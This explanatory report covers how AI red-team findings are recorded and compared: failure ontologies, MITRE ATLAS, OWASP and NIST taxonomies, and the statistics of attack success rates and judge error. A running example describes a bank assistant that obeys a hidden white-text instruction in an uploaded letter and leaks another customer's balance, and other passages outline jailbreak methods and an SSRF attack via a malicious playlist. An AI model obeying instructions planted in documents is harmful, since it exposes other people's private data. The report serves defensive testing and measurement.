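- Tactics, techniques and procedures describe the attack. A tactic is a broad stage such as reconnaissance, a technique is a method, and a procedure is the exact series of steps that someone else would need to repeat it.
- The weakness is whatever in the system makes the attack possible.
- The impact is what happens as a result.

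One attack may use several techniques, exploit several weaknesses and have several impacts.

One of the paper's five case studies concerns a service that used generative AI to process video. Acting as an adversarial user, the testers scanned the services that the application relied on. They then wrote and submitted a malicious playlist file, which tells video software where to fetch each part of a video. Finally, they checked the replies for details of internal resources.

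The weakness was server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch things from addresses the attacker cannot reach. It came from an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing component. The impact was privilege escalation, in which the attacker gained access rights meant for someone else. The service updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

Microsoft took the techniques in this case from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. It took the weakness, CWE-918, from CWE, a separate catalogue of software flaws. An engineer who knew only the techniques and the impact could not have worked out that FFmpeg needed an update.

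The ontology allows for actors who mean no harm, but the attack vocabulary describes them poorly. Another case study examines how a chatbot responds to a user in distress. Its second tactic is labelled "Defense Evasion", although a user describing depressive thoughts is not evading anything.

The bank's finding fits the ontology well. The actor is the fraudster, the technique is the hidden instruction, and the impact is the leaked balance. The two weaknesses are that the model follows instructions it finds in documents and that the search can read every customer's account.

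The ontology has no field for the 7 in 200, though, or for who judged the replies, how serious the failure is, or whether anyone has fixed it. In a case study on gender bias, Microsoft's team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand, but the published record has no field for the count. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not present the ontology as finished, and they invite other teams to use the parts that suit them and to develop tools that make findings easier to communicate.

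### Catalogues of attacks

Microsoft fills in the technique, where it can, from ATT&CK or from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains both. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics in its July version, each with numbered techniques. The bank's finding needs six of these numbers:

| What happens at the bank | ATLAS entry |
|---|---|
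| The fraudster plants a letter in the document store | AML.T0070, RAG Poisoning |
| White text hides the instruction from human readers | AML.T0068, LLM Prompt Obfuscation |
| The model follows the instruction in the letter | AML.T0051.001, LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| The assistant fetches the other customer's summary | AML.T0085.000, Data from AI Services: RAG Databases |
| The reply reveals the balance | AML.T0057, LLM Data Leakage |
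| The other customer suffers | AML.T0048.003, User Harm |

A security team can use this sequence to follow the attack step by step and see several points where it could interrupt the attack. But ATLAS describes what attackers do, so none of the six entries records that the search had access to every account, and they have no field for frequency or severity.

Each entry does have a "maturity" rating, which a reader could easily mistake for severity. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. The lowest level, "feasible", means the technique has worked in research. MITRE rates indirect prompt injection "demonstrated" and direct prompt injection "realized". These ratings describe the techniques in general, not how badly the bank's assistant failed.

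Two people may also give the same attack different ATLAS numbers. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe one of their cases as jailbreaking a model with text laid over an image, but code it as prompt injection (AML.T0051). ATLAS has a separate number for jailbreaks (AML.T0054), which they use in their next case.

The standards agency NIST publishes a second catalogue, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2, 2025 edition). It classifies attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. For generative AI it distinguishes four goals: making the system unavailable, corrupting its output, compromising privacy, and enabling misuse. In these terms, the bank's finding is an indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy. That label is shorter than the six ATLAS numbers and probably more useful to a compliance officer, but it omits the planted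 letter and the white text.

### OWASP's two lists

In August, OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which covers the risks it considers most critical in applications built on language models. The bank's finding could go under half of them.

The first entry, LLM01:2026, is prompt injection. The second is sensitive information disclosure, which occurs when a system exposes confidential data through an unauthorised channel (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). The third is excessive agency, and one of its main causes is excessive permissions, such as the right to read every account.

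Two more categories may apply. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that LLM08:2026, hidden context exposure, covers any material given to the model that the user is not meant to see. LLM09:2026 covers weaknesses in the retrieval system.

The entries overlap because the list mixes attacker actions such as prompt injection, results such as disclosure, and system properties such as excessive permissions. This does little harm in a list meant to help developers set priorities, but it is a problem when people use the list to classify findings, because two banks could correctly report identical findings under different numbers.

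The numbers also change between editions. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that the 2026 edition kept all ten categories but reordered eight of them. LLM03 meant supply-chain risk in 2025 and now means excessive agency, so a record that contains only "LLM03" is ambiguous.

OWASP's other list, the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, dates from December 2025 and has its own numbering, ASI01 to ASI10. According to Invicti, the older list applies when the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies when the model takes actions with tools and keeps memory between sessions. The bank's assistant only reads and replies, so the older list fits better. If the bank let it transfer money, the hidden instruction could also count as goal hijacking, one of the agentic risks.

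### Harms to people

So far, only the last of the ATLAS codes, User Harm, has covered the other customer, who has lost some privacy and may now be a target for fraud. MITRE defines User Harm broadly, as harm, including financial and reputational harm, to "individual victims of the attack", but this definition assumes there was an attack.

Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, start from the people affected and distinguish five kinds of harm. Representational harms include demeaning stereotypes, and allocative harms include unfair refusals of loans or jobs. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups. Interpersonal harms include violations of privacy, and the fifth kind affects society as a whole.

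The bank's customer suffered an interpersonal harm. The travel company's passenger who gets worse advice for writing in broken English suffers a quality-of-service harm, which does not fit naturally into the attack catalogues. But an engineer who reads only "interpersonal harm, privacy" cannot tell what to repair.

| Scheme | What it classifies | The bank's finding | What has no slot |
|---|---|---|---|
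| Ontology of Bullwinkel and colleagues | The parts of a failure | Fraudster, hidden instruction, two weaknesses, leaked balance | Frequency, judge, severity, status |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacks, by goal, stage and access | Indirect prompt injection, privacy compromise | Failures without an attacker; the count |
| MITRE ATLAS | What attackers do, step by step | Six numbers | The over-wide search; the count; severity |
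| OWASP list for language models | Priority risks in applications | LLM01, LLM02 and LLM03, arguably LLM08 and LLM09 | Who suffered and how; the count |
| OWASP list for agents | Priority risks when models act | Goal hijacking, if the assistant could act | Who suffered and how; the count |
| Shelby and colleagues | Harms to people and society | Interpersonal harm: violation of privacy | Technique and weakness |

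### What gets lost in translation

The schemes are most alike in how they classify the attack technique. Microsoft's "cross-prompt injection attack" is what NIST and MITRE call "indirect prompt injection", and OWASP includes it under "prompt injection". But OWASP's definition, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, includes input from a legitimate user that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, while ATLAS requires an adversary. A company that counts prompt injections by OWASP's definition could therefore include accidents that a company using ATLAS would leave out.

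OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS and the EU AI Act. OWASP's 2026 list for language models also has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine frameworks and, according to Invicti, specifies the version of each. The appendix includes NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1 but not AI 100-2, so a team that used the vocabulary of AI 100-2 would have to map its terms to the OWASP risks itself.

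Crosswalks help identify which controls apply to a type of risk, but they are less useful for passing on a particular finding because they can only translate what someone wrote down. Suppose the bank's testers record only AML.T0051.001. The IT department converts this to LLM01:2026, and the compliance officer looks up the matching controls. Each conversion is correct, but the compliance officer still cannot tell whether the hidden instruction exposed a customer's balance or only changed the style of the assistant's answer.

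Filing a finding only as sensitive information disclosure is also inadequate because it leaves out the cause, which could be a hidden instruction or a programming error that showed one customer's screen to another.

### Why technique, weakness and harm need separate fields

The technique, weakness and harm in a finding can each change while the other two stay the same, so a single label such as "prompt injection data leak" is a poor compromise.

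Suppose the bank's developers read that label and add a filter that removes white text from uploaded letters. The original attack stops working and they close the finding, but both weaknesses remain. A fraudster could put the instruction in ordinary black text on page nine, and the search would still have access to every account.

If they instead limit the search to the logged-in customer's records, no hidden instruction can make the model fetch someone else's balance. The model may still obey instructions in letters, so a fraudster could perhaps make it give false advice. That would be a different harm from the same technique, so it belongs in a separate finding.

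Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that developers must assume a language model given untrusted input can produce any output and will reveal any private information in that input. If so, the developers would do better to start with the access rights. They can see this only if the record lists the two weaknesses separately from the technique.

The harm field matters most to people who will never see the code. A regulator doesn't need to know about white text to understand that a stranger learned how much money someone had. A separate field also makes it possible to record harm that happens without an attack. For the passenger who writes in broken English, the technique field would say "none, ordinary request" and the harm field would say "worse service".

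The weakness in that case might be recorded as "unknown", and a shared record should allow that answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that testers who get a harmful reply often have little idea why the prompt worked. A guess in the weakness field could lead developers to fix the wrong thing.

### A minimum shared record

According to the same passage, testers also often do not know how likely a prompt is to produce harmful content again, or whether the reply counts as harmful, since people disagree. The record therefore needs a field for how often the prompt works and another for the judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decided whether the reply was harmful. Conventional software flaws need these fields less, because they are usually reproducible and their severity is fairly easy to assess.

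The remaining fields come from the gaps in the table of schemes and from the misunderstandings at the travel company. Eleven fields seem to be enough:

| Field | Entry for the bank's finding |
|---|---|
| Identifier | BANK-014, the same in every report, repair ticket and letter |
| System and version | Customer assistant 3.2, with its model, instructions, filters and document store as they stood on the test date |
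| Threat model | A fraudster with an ordinary account who can upload letters, cannot see the assistant's instructions, and wants another customer's financial details |
| Conditions | Test copy with invented customers; English only; same letter and question each time; a new conversation for each attempt |
| Technique | Hidden instruction in an uploaded letter (ATLAS 2026.07: AML.T0051.001; OWASP: LLM01:2026) |
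| Weakness | The search can read every customer's account; the model follows instructions it finds in documents |
| Harm | A customer loses privacy and may become a target for fraud |
| Frequency | 7 of 200 attempts; 0 of 200 with the instruction typed into the chat |
| Judge | A script that searched for the exact balance found 6; a person who read every reply found 1 more |
| Severity | High for the live service, because real customers' accounts would be within reach; assessed by the bank's security lead |
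| Status | Open; the developer is restricting the search; retest to follow |

The identifier lets the developer's repair ticket, the compliance officer's risk register and a letter to the regulator refer to the same event, even if they describe it in completely different language.

The judge field shows how a count can depend on who or what judges the attempts. In the seventh successful attempt, the assistant wrote that the other customer had "a little over four thousand pounds", which the script missed because it was looking for exact figures. A team that used only the script would have reported 6 in 200 instead of 7. Applying either number to other letters or other customers requires statistical analysis.

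In the fields for technique, weakness and harm, a plain description should come first, followed by any codes and their editions. In April, MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (*Updates*, 2026), but the July version of ATLAS still has "Defense Evasion". Without an edition, a record with that label could refer to the current ATLAS or an old version of ATT&CK. A plain description such as "hidden instruction in an uploaded letter" will still make sense after both catalogues have changed.

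The record leaves out Microsoft's "procedure", the exact steps and wording of the attack. Developers can keep these in a restricted file under the same identifier, so the record can go to governance staff and regulators before the repair is finished.

Few readers will need all eleven fields. Developers will probably look first at the conditions and the weakness, operators at the version and status, governance staff at the severity, and regulators at the harm.

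### Why severity depends on the setting

Severity is the field most likely to cause arguments, because it is the only one that people cannot settle by examining the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the same model could help someone write stories or summarise patients' records, and the second use is clearly riskier. At the bank, 7 successes in 200 would matter very little if the store held only branch opening hours, but more if the summaries included home addresses, since the person searching might be a violent former partner.

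Who can trigger the failure also matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user receives it by accident than when an attacker forces it out of the system. The bank's case is somewhat different, because the attacker is not the person harmed. Still, if the assistant revealed other people's balances to customers who had asked only about their own, the bank would have to expect leaks every day, even without a fraudster.

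A finding's category doesn't determine its severity. According to Invicti, OWASP's scale for hidden context exposure runs from "informational" to "critical", depending on what an attacker could do with the exposed material. A finding under LLM01 is also not necessarily worse than one under LLM07, even though LLM01 ranks higher among OWASP's ten risks.

The ranking gives three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and the rest to data on incidents in public vulnerability databases. Of the 7,714 incidents, 6,639 contained enough detail to classify. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on the incident data alone. Misinformation ranked near the top in the incident data but near the bottom in the vote.

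Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in software products, so a bank assistant that obeyed instructions in a letter might never appear in one. The low count for prompt injection therefore cannot establish that defences are working, though they may be. Invicti takes the count as a sign that they are, and OWASP attributes it to security teams' efforts to stop prompt injection.

The record should also keep severity separate from frequency. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines risk as the likelihood that a threat will exploit a vulnerability together with the severity of the impact. If the bank merged the two, someone might see the 3.5% frequency and mark the finding as minor, although a fraudster can upload the letter again.

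The severity entry therefore needs a setting, a reason and the assessor's name. The model's developer might rate the hidden instruction as moderate across all its customers' products, while the bank rates it as high for its own assistant. The record can include both ratings if each is labelled with its setting. If the bank later lets the assistant transfer money, the result of 7 in 200 is still accurate for the old test, but someone has to reassess the severity.

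## When can two red-team numbers be compared?

Buyers may compare frequencies such as the bank's 7 in 200 across vendors, and developers may compare them from month to month to see whether a repair worked. The figure is usually an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that a judge counted as successes under stated conditions. If one assistant has an ASR of 4% and another has 8%, the first may be twice as safe, or the second assistant's testers may have tried more often or used a judge that raised more false alarms.

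### What the rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft, argues that red teams often compare numbers that measure different things, without noticing. It illustrates the problem with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors use these percentages to estimate what would happen to patients outside the trial. If the researchers had counted survival at two years for the new drug and at three years for the standard treatment, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients took part.

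On this account, an ASR is an estimate of a probability that the testers never observe directly. Three things define that probability. The success criteria specify which replies count as failures. The distribution of goals specifies which harmful requests an attacker might make and how common each one is. The conditions cover the attacker's access, resources and method. Chouldechova and colleagues call the combination a probabilistic threat model, a more formal version of the threat model that the travel company's team wrote. In the test, a finite list of requests stands in for the distribution of goals, and a judge stands in for the criteria.

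A comparison of two rates is sound if it meets two requirements, and running more attacks helps with neither. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate measures the probability it is meant to estimate.

Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply these requirements to a team that only wants to show that a failure can happen, so their criticism doesn't undermine NVIDIA's view that one failure is enough for a finding.

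### One try or the best of many

The name "attack success rate" is a little misleading because the figure is usually the share of *goals* the attacker reached. "Get instructions for a phishing website" is one goal, and a tester may try it once or 400 times.

Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent. The chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. For the same system, one team could correctly report a 1% success rate per try and another a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries.

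Some published comparisons mix success rates from one try with rates from many. Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to a version of Meta's Llama 2 model, against 31% for an established method called GCG. GCG automatically searches for a string of characters to add to the request, and Huang and colleagues took one reply per request when they tested it. Generation Exploitation varies the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each next word. For each request, they collected eight replies under each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to select the most promising of the 392. With that many tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success, so the figures cannot show which method is better.

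Chouldechova and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the extra tries. They used the same 100 requests (the MaliciousInstruct set) and two sizes of Llama 2. For each request, they sampled 49 replies under each of the 49 settings, or about 240,000 replies per model.

On the larger model, the single-try rate stayed at about 20% under almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's choices are), but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. The smaller model's single-try rate rose more noticeably with temperature.

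The single-try rate can stay flat while the best-of-many rate climbs, because the best-of-many rate also depends on how successes are spread across requests. Suppose one request in 100 works every time and the other 99 never work. The single-try and best-of-100 rates are both 1%. If every request instead works 1% of the time, the single-try rate is still 1%, but the best-of-100 rate is 63%. More random settings moved Llama 2 towards the second pattern. They lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, which is enough when the attacker has many tries. Converting a single-try rate into a best-of-many rate therefore requires results for each request.

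Extra tries can also make an elaborate attack look more effective than it is. Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreak methods roughly 50 tries, but their baseline sent the unaltered request to the model only once. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the baseline with 50 tries per request at a high temperature. On the smaller Llama 2 model, it succeeded at least once for 83% of the 160 requests. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88%, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are not strictly comparable either. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and newer models may refuse more consistently, but an attack still needs to be compared with a baseline that gets the same number of tries.

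Two red-team numbers with the same label can measure different things. Some researchers use "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one attack reached, while others use it for the success rate of the single best attack applied to every goal. The second figure is inflated if the researchers chose the best attack using the same requests they scored it on.

The right count depends on the decision. The single-try rate better reflects what happens when a customer asks once, while the best-of-many rate better reflects the chances of a fraudster who can keep trying. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for detecting prompt injection in web pages, reports both for its adaptive attacks, giving the share of 1,024 cases in which the first attempt worked and the share in which any attempt did. Reporting both takes almost no extra work, and other teams could easily do the same.

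### Requests that don't represent the harm

Even if two teams count results in the same way, their numbers may not measure safety, because the requests they test may not be harmful. Chu and colleagues used 160 requests that were meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of those policies forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They found that complying would clearly break the policy for one request, arguably for seven, and clearly not for two. Yet Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this category, among the most alarming results in their study.

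Comparing failure rates across types of harm has a related weakness. If a model fails on 30% of requests about crime and 10% of requests about hate speech, it may be weaker on crime, or the crime requests may have been harder to handle safely. There is no standard way to make two lists of requests equally difficult. The comparison makes sense if both lists reflect what users of a live system send, since the rates then describe how often each type of failure occurs in practice.

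### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can miss real successes and can also flag harmless replies. On average, the reported rate for single tries is:

reported rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

Errors of an ordinary size are enough to reverse a ranking:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 10% | 20% |
| Real successes the judge catches | 90% | 70% |
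| Harmless replies the judge flags | 10% | 2% |
| Reported rate | 9% + 9% = 18% | 14% + 1.6% = 15.6% |

Assistant B is twice as easy to attack but looks safer. The two columns might come from two judges, or from one judge that interprets the two assistants' styles differently. This can happen even when overall accuracy is the same for both assistants. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is right 80% of the time on each of two systems, and both systems actually fail half the time, yet the reported failure rates are 46% and 60%.

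In one jailbreak study, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. The study also found that both kinds of judge often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six widely used automatic judges on two sets of replies that people had already labelled. One set had 330 replies, none of them outright refusals, and people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. Mu's percentages imply that the judge from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, flagged 85 replies. It was wrong about 30 of those and missed 18 real successes. The best judge, JADES, flagged 77. The resulting success rates, about 26% and 23%, are close to the true 22% only because many of the errors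 cancelled out. The errors might not cancel out on another model's replies. Both sets are in English, and the developers of JADES built the second set, though JADES ranked first on both.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found much weaker agreement between automatic judges and people. Of 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, human labelers agreed with the judge on only 1,437. On a balanced selection of these replies, four other judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, one of the four, agreed with people on 88% of the replies in one of Mu's sets, but its accuracy here fell as low as 45% for some combinations of attack and model.

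The gap probably comes mostly from how the researchers chose the replies. They left out everything the first judge had passed as safe, including many easy refusals, so "coin flip" describes performance on hard cases, not on a typical day's log. The result still matters because successful attacks tend to produce hard cases.

A judge's false alarms inflate an attack's success rate more when the attack gets more tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and at least one flagged reply in 100 tries counts as a success, a system that never fails will have a reported rate of 63%, assuming the errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with an attack called Best-of-N, which may try a request up to 10,000 times with small random changes. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest raw success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after each attack's rate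 was multiplied by the share of its flagged replies that were truly harmful. That correction is crude, because a goal with several flagged replies is more likely to include a real success. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal rather than stopping at the first. It also found that a panel of judges did not eliminate the errors, because the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

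If a team knows how often its judge errs, it can work backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula from 1978 for imperfect diagnostic tests:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of successes caught − false-alarm rate)

For assistant A this gives (18 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10), or 10%, and for assistant B (15.6 − 2) ÷ (70 − 2), or 20%, which restores the correct order. But the team has to estimate the judge's error rates from replies that people have labelled, and those estimates are uncertain too. In one example from Lee and colleagues, where the judge raises false alarms 30% of the time, the team needs about 200 labelled replies to bring the uncertainty below ten percentage points, even with an unlimited number of test replies.

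The formula also fails when the judge is weak, because the divisor approaches zero and the corrected rate becomes unstable (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). Reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge errs equally on all of them, the same assumption that caused trouble for assistants A and B.

Correction can leave a comparison inconclusive. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected the two sides of a comparison separately. The plausible range for the difference ran from 14.6 points in one direction to 19.7 in the other, so the evaluation could not establish which side was higher.

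### How much of a difference could be chance

With a perfect judge and a sensible count, a rate from a limited number of attempts would still vary from one test to the next. A standard way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval, where p is the observed rate, n the number of attempts, and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For the bank's 7 in 200, p is 0.035 and the interval runs from about 1.7% to 7.0%. The procedure is designed so that about 95% of the intervals it produces contain the true rate. Suppose the bank changes a filter, repeats the test and gets 3 in 200, with an interval of roughly 0.5% to 4.3%. Even if the filter had done nothing, a split at least as uneven as 7 and 3 would occur about one time in three. The compliance officer therefore can't yet conclude that the bank has cut the risk by more than half, and the bank needs more attempts before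 anyone can say whether the filter helped.

The interval also applies to only one letter, because the bank's tester uploaded the same one 200 times. For letters in general, the sample size is one. Testing twenty different letters ten times each would take the same number of attempts and show much more about the range of possible attacks. The analysis would then have to treat attempts with the same letter as related, since one cleverly worded letter could account for most of the successes.

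### How the instructions move the number

The instructions testers receive also affect the rate. The most direct test of this so far is in a November 2026 study by Feffer and colleagues, which also found thirteen ways such instructions differ. They took five real sets of instructions, from exercises run by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite each set to target one of three types of harm (to autonomy, physical or psychological) at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the next named loss of life, and the narrowest also named instructions for making the poison ricin.

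The attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each of the resulting 45 versions and refined them against each of the five target models, whose weights anyone can download. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when their instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was lower when the instructions defined harm explicitly (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Medium-length instructions succeeded less often (14.9%) than short ones (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%). More detail about the target could also lower the success rate. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, instructions about physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time and those that named ricin 5.3%, apparently because the model has stronger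 safeguards on that subject.

The examples and definitions came with the original instructions, so their effects may partly reflect other features of the same texts. The results for type of harm and level of detail are firmer because the researchers assigned those themselves.

The study's odds factors of 1.24 for the type of harm and 1.31 for the target model correspond to modest changes in rates. The first would raise a rate of 17% to about 20%, and the second would raise it to about 21%. Both factors are rough estimates because they come from only three types of harm and five models.

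The near-tie also depends on which models are compared. When Feffer and colleagues added a leading proprietary model, which resisted far more of the attacks, the variation between targets rose enough to make the equivalent factor about 5.7. The direction of the instructions' effects did not change. So the type of harm matters about as much as the model when the models are similarly easy to attack, and much less when one is far better defended.

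To compare two red-team rates, a reader needs the instructions behind each one. If the instructions name different harms, the distributions of goals differ, so the rates estimate different probabilities even when the system is the same. Feffer and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret even a single rate without its instructions. That goes slightly too far, because a reader still learns that some attacks worked.

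### What to publish with a rate

A reader can judge whether two rates are comparable only if each comes with the following:

- The success criteria, in words that another team could apply, with a few borderline replies and the decisions on them.
- The number of goals, where they came from, and whether the team used the same ones to develop the attack.
- The system's version and settings, including its temperature, standing instructions and filters.
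- The attack method, the attacker's access, and the instructions given to the human testers or the attacking model. If the wording is too dangerous to print, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing it along their thirteen dimensions.
- The number of tries per goal and the rule for counting a goal as reached, with the single-try rate alongside any best-of-many rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends separate counts of the calls to the target, to the model that writes the attacks and to the judge, because an attack that makes few calls to the target may still be expensive.
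- A baseline in which the team puts the unaltered requests to the same system, with the same settings and the same number of tries.
- The judge's version, instructions and threshold, and its error rates against human labels for each system and each type of attack. If the judge also guided the attack, the team should say so, since the attack may have learned to fool it.
- The raw counts, the number of attempts the team discarded and why, and an interval with a statement of what it covers.

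Chouldechova and colleagues found that they often could not correct other people's comparisons because the published data lacked the necessary detail, so they had to run their own experiments. Logging every attempt, in order, avoids much of this problem. The log of a best-of-100 test is enough to calculate the single-try rate, but a team that tried each goal once would have to test the system again to get the best-of-100 rate.

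## What can a red-team result prove about safety?

Suppose the bank has now limited its assistant's search to the logged-in customer's records. A new team runs 520 different attacks and finds no leak, and someone drafts a line for the launch papers saying the assistant is safe.

A red-team result can bear on three claims. The first is that a failure is possible, which a single reproduced leak establishes if the judge was right. The second is that failures are rarer than a stated rate, such as one attack in a hundred, which takes a count of trials and some arithmetic to support. The line in the launch papers makes the third and much broader claim, that the system is safe in use. This claim includes requests nobody tried, so no count can support it without assumptions about how closely the test resembles real use.

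Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result can support a claim about rates. Kaur thinks that a laboratory can calculate in advance which claims a test will support, and that critics who regard safety benchmarks as close to worthless have overcorrected.

### How far a clean result should move a belief

Suppose the bank would accept an assistant that leaks in 0.5% of attacks but not one that leaks in 1%, and it doesn't know which it has. An assistant with the 1% rate would get through 520 independent attacks without a leak about 0.5% of the time, and one with the 0.5% rate about 7.4% of the time. A test with no leaks is unlikely in either case, but it is about 14 times as likely with the better assistant.

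Statisticians call the comparison a likelihood ratio. It is the probability of the result if the risk is elevated, divided by the probability of the same result if the risk is acceptable. For no failures in n independent trials it is

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p_u) ÷ (1 − p_s)]^n

where p_u is the elevated harm rate and p_s the acceptable one. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. To update a belief, multiply the odds before the test by the ratio. Here the ratio is about 0.07, so if the bank started with even odds, it should now put the chance that it has the worse assistant at about 7%.

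If the leak were more serious, the bank might need to tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The worse assistant would pass all 520 attacks 59% of the time and the better one 77% of the time, a ratio of only 0.77. Even odds of having the worse assistant would become a 44% chance. The team would learn very little from the same work, because either assistant would usually pass every attack.

Kaur also turns the formula round to find how many clean trials a claim needs. If the ratio has to fall to a threshold τ, and the acceptable rate is a fraction r of the elevated one, then approximately

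n = −ln τ ÷ [p_u × (1 − r)]

Each tenfold drop in the harm rate therefore requires ten times as many trials. The table gives Kaur's figures when the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate.

| What a clean sheet achieves | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds that risk is elevated | 138 trials | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Holds false certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
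| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

False certification means that a system with the elevated rate, p_u, passes every trial by chance. Its probability is (1 − p_u)^n, which is just under 5% for 299 trials at 1%. The chance that a system that passed every trial is unsafe is a different figure, though the two are easily confused. If the bank's system was equally likely to have the 1% rate or the acceptable 0.5% rate before testing, there is still about an 18% chance that it has the 1% rate after passing all 299 trials, because a system at 0.5% would pass them all only 22% of the time.

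The choice of row depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the system is safe, Kaur's rule requires the hundredfold cut.

If testers can run at most 100,000 trials, and finding no harmful outputs has to halve the odds, the boundary is a harm rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, testers can't run a large enough set of fixed prompts. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, because nobody has good estimates of those rates.

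A test in which every attack fails still gives an upper bound on the success rate. After 520 trials without a successful attack, the bank can say with 95% confidence that attacks like these succeed less than 0.57% of the time, or one in 174. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many requests the assistant receives. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of queries. Even if the test requests were typical of real use, an assistant that receives 10,000 requests a day could fail 57 times a day and stay within the bound.

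Kaur also finds that at a 1% harm rate, seeing no failures in 520 trials is stronger evidence about the rate than seeing one. A system with a 1% rate should fail about five times in 520 trials, so, as Kaur notes, even one failure is evidence for the safer system, though weaker than no failures. At rates well below 0.1%, one failure roughly doubles the odds of elevated risk, while no failures barely changes them. Kaur treats whether the system can leak at all as a separate question, which a reproduced failure can answer but 520 trials without a failure can't.

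### The audit of eight suites

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight published test suites. At a harm rate of 1%, seven have the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5%. At 0.1%, 2,995 prompts are needed, and the largest suite has 2,100. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would give no harmful responses 59% of the time on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, and 73% of the time on StrongREJECT, which has 313.

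The suites do worse at showing that one model is safer than another. If a new model halved the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, AdvBench would detect the improvement 23% of the time, and HarmBench, which has 400 prompts, would detect it 19% of the time. The best of the eight suites would detect it 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

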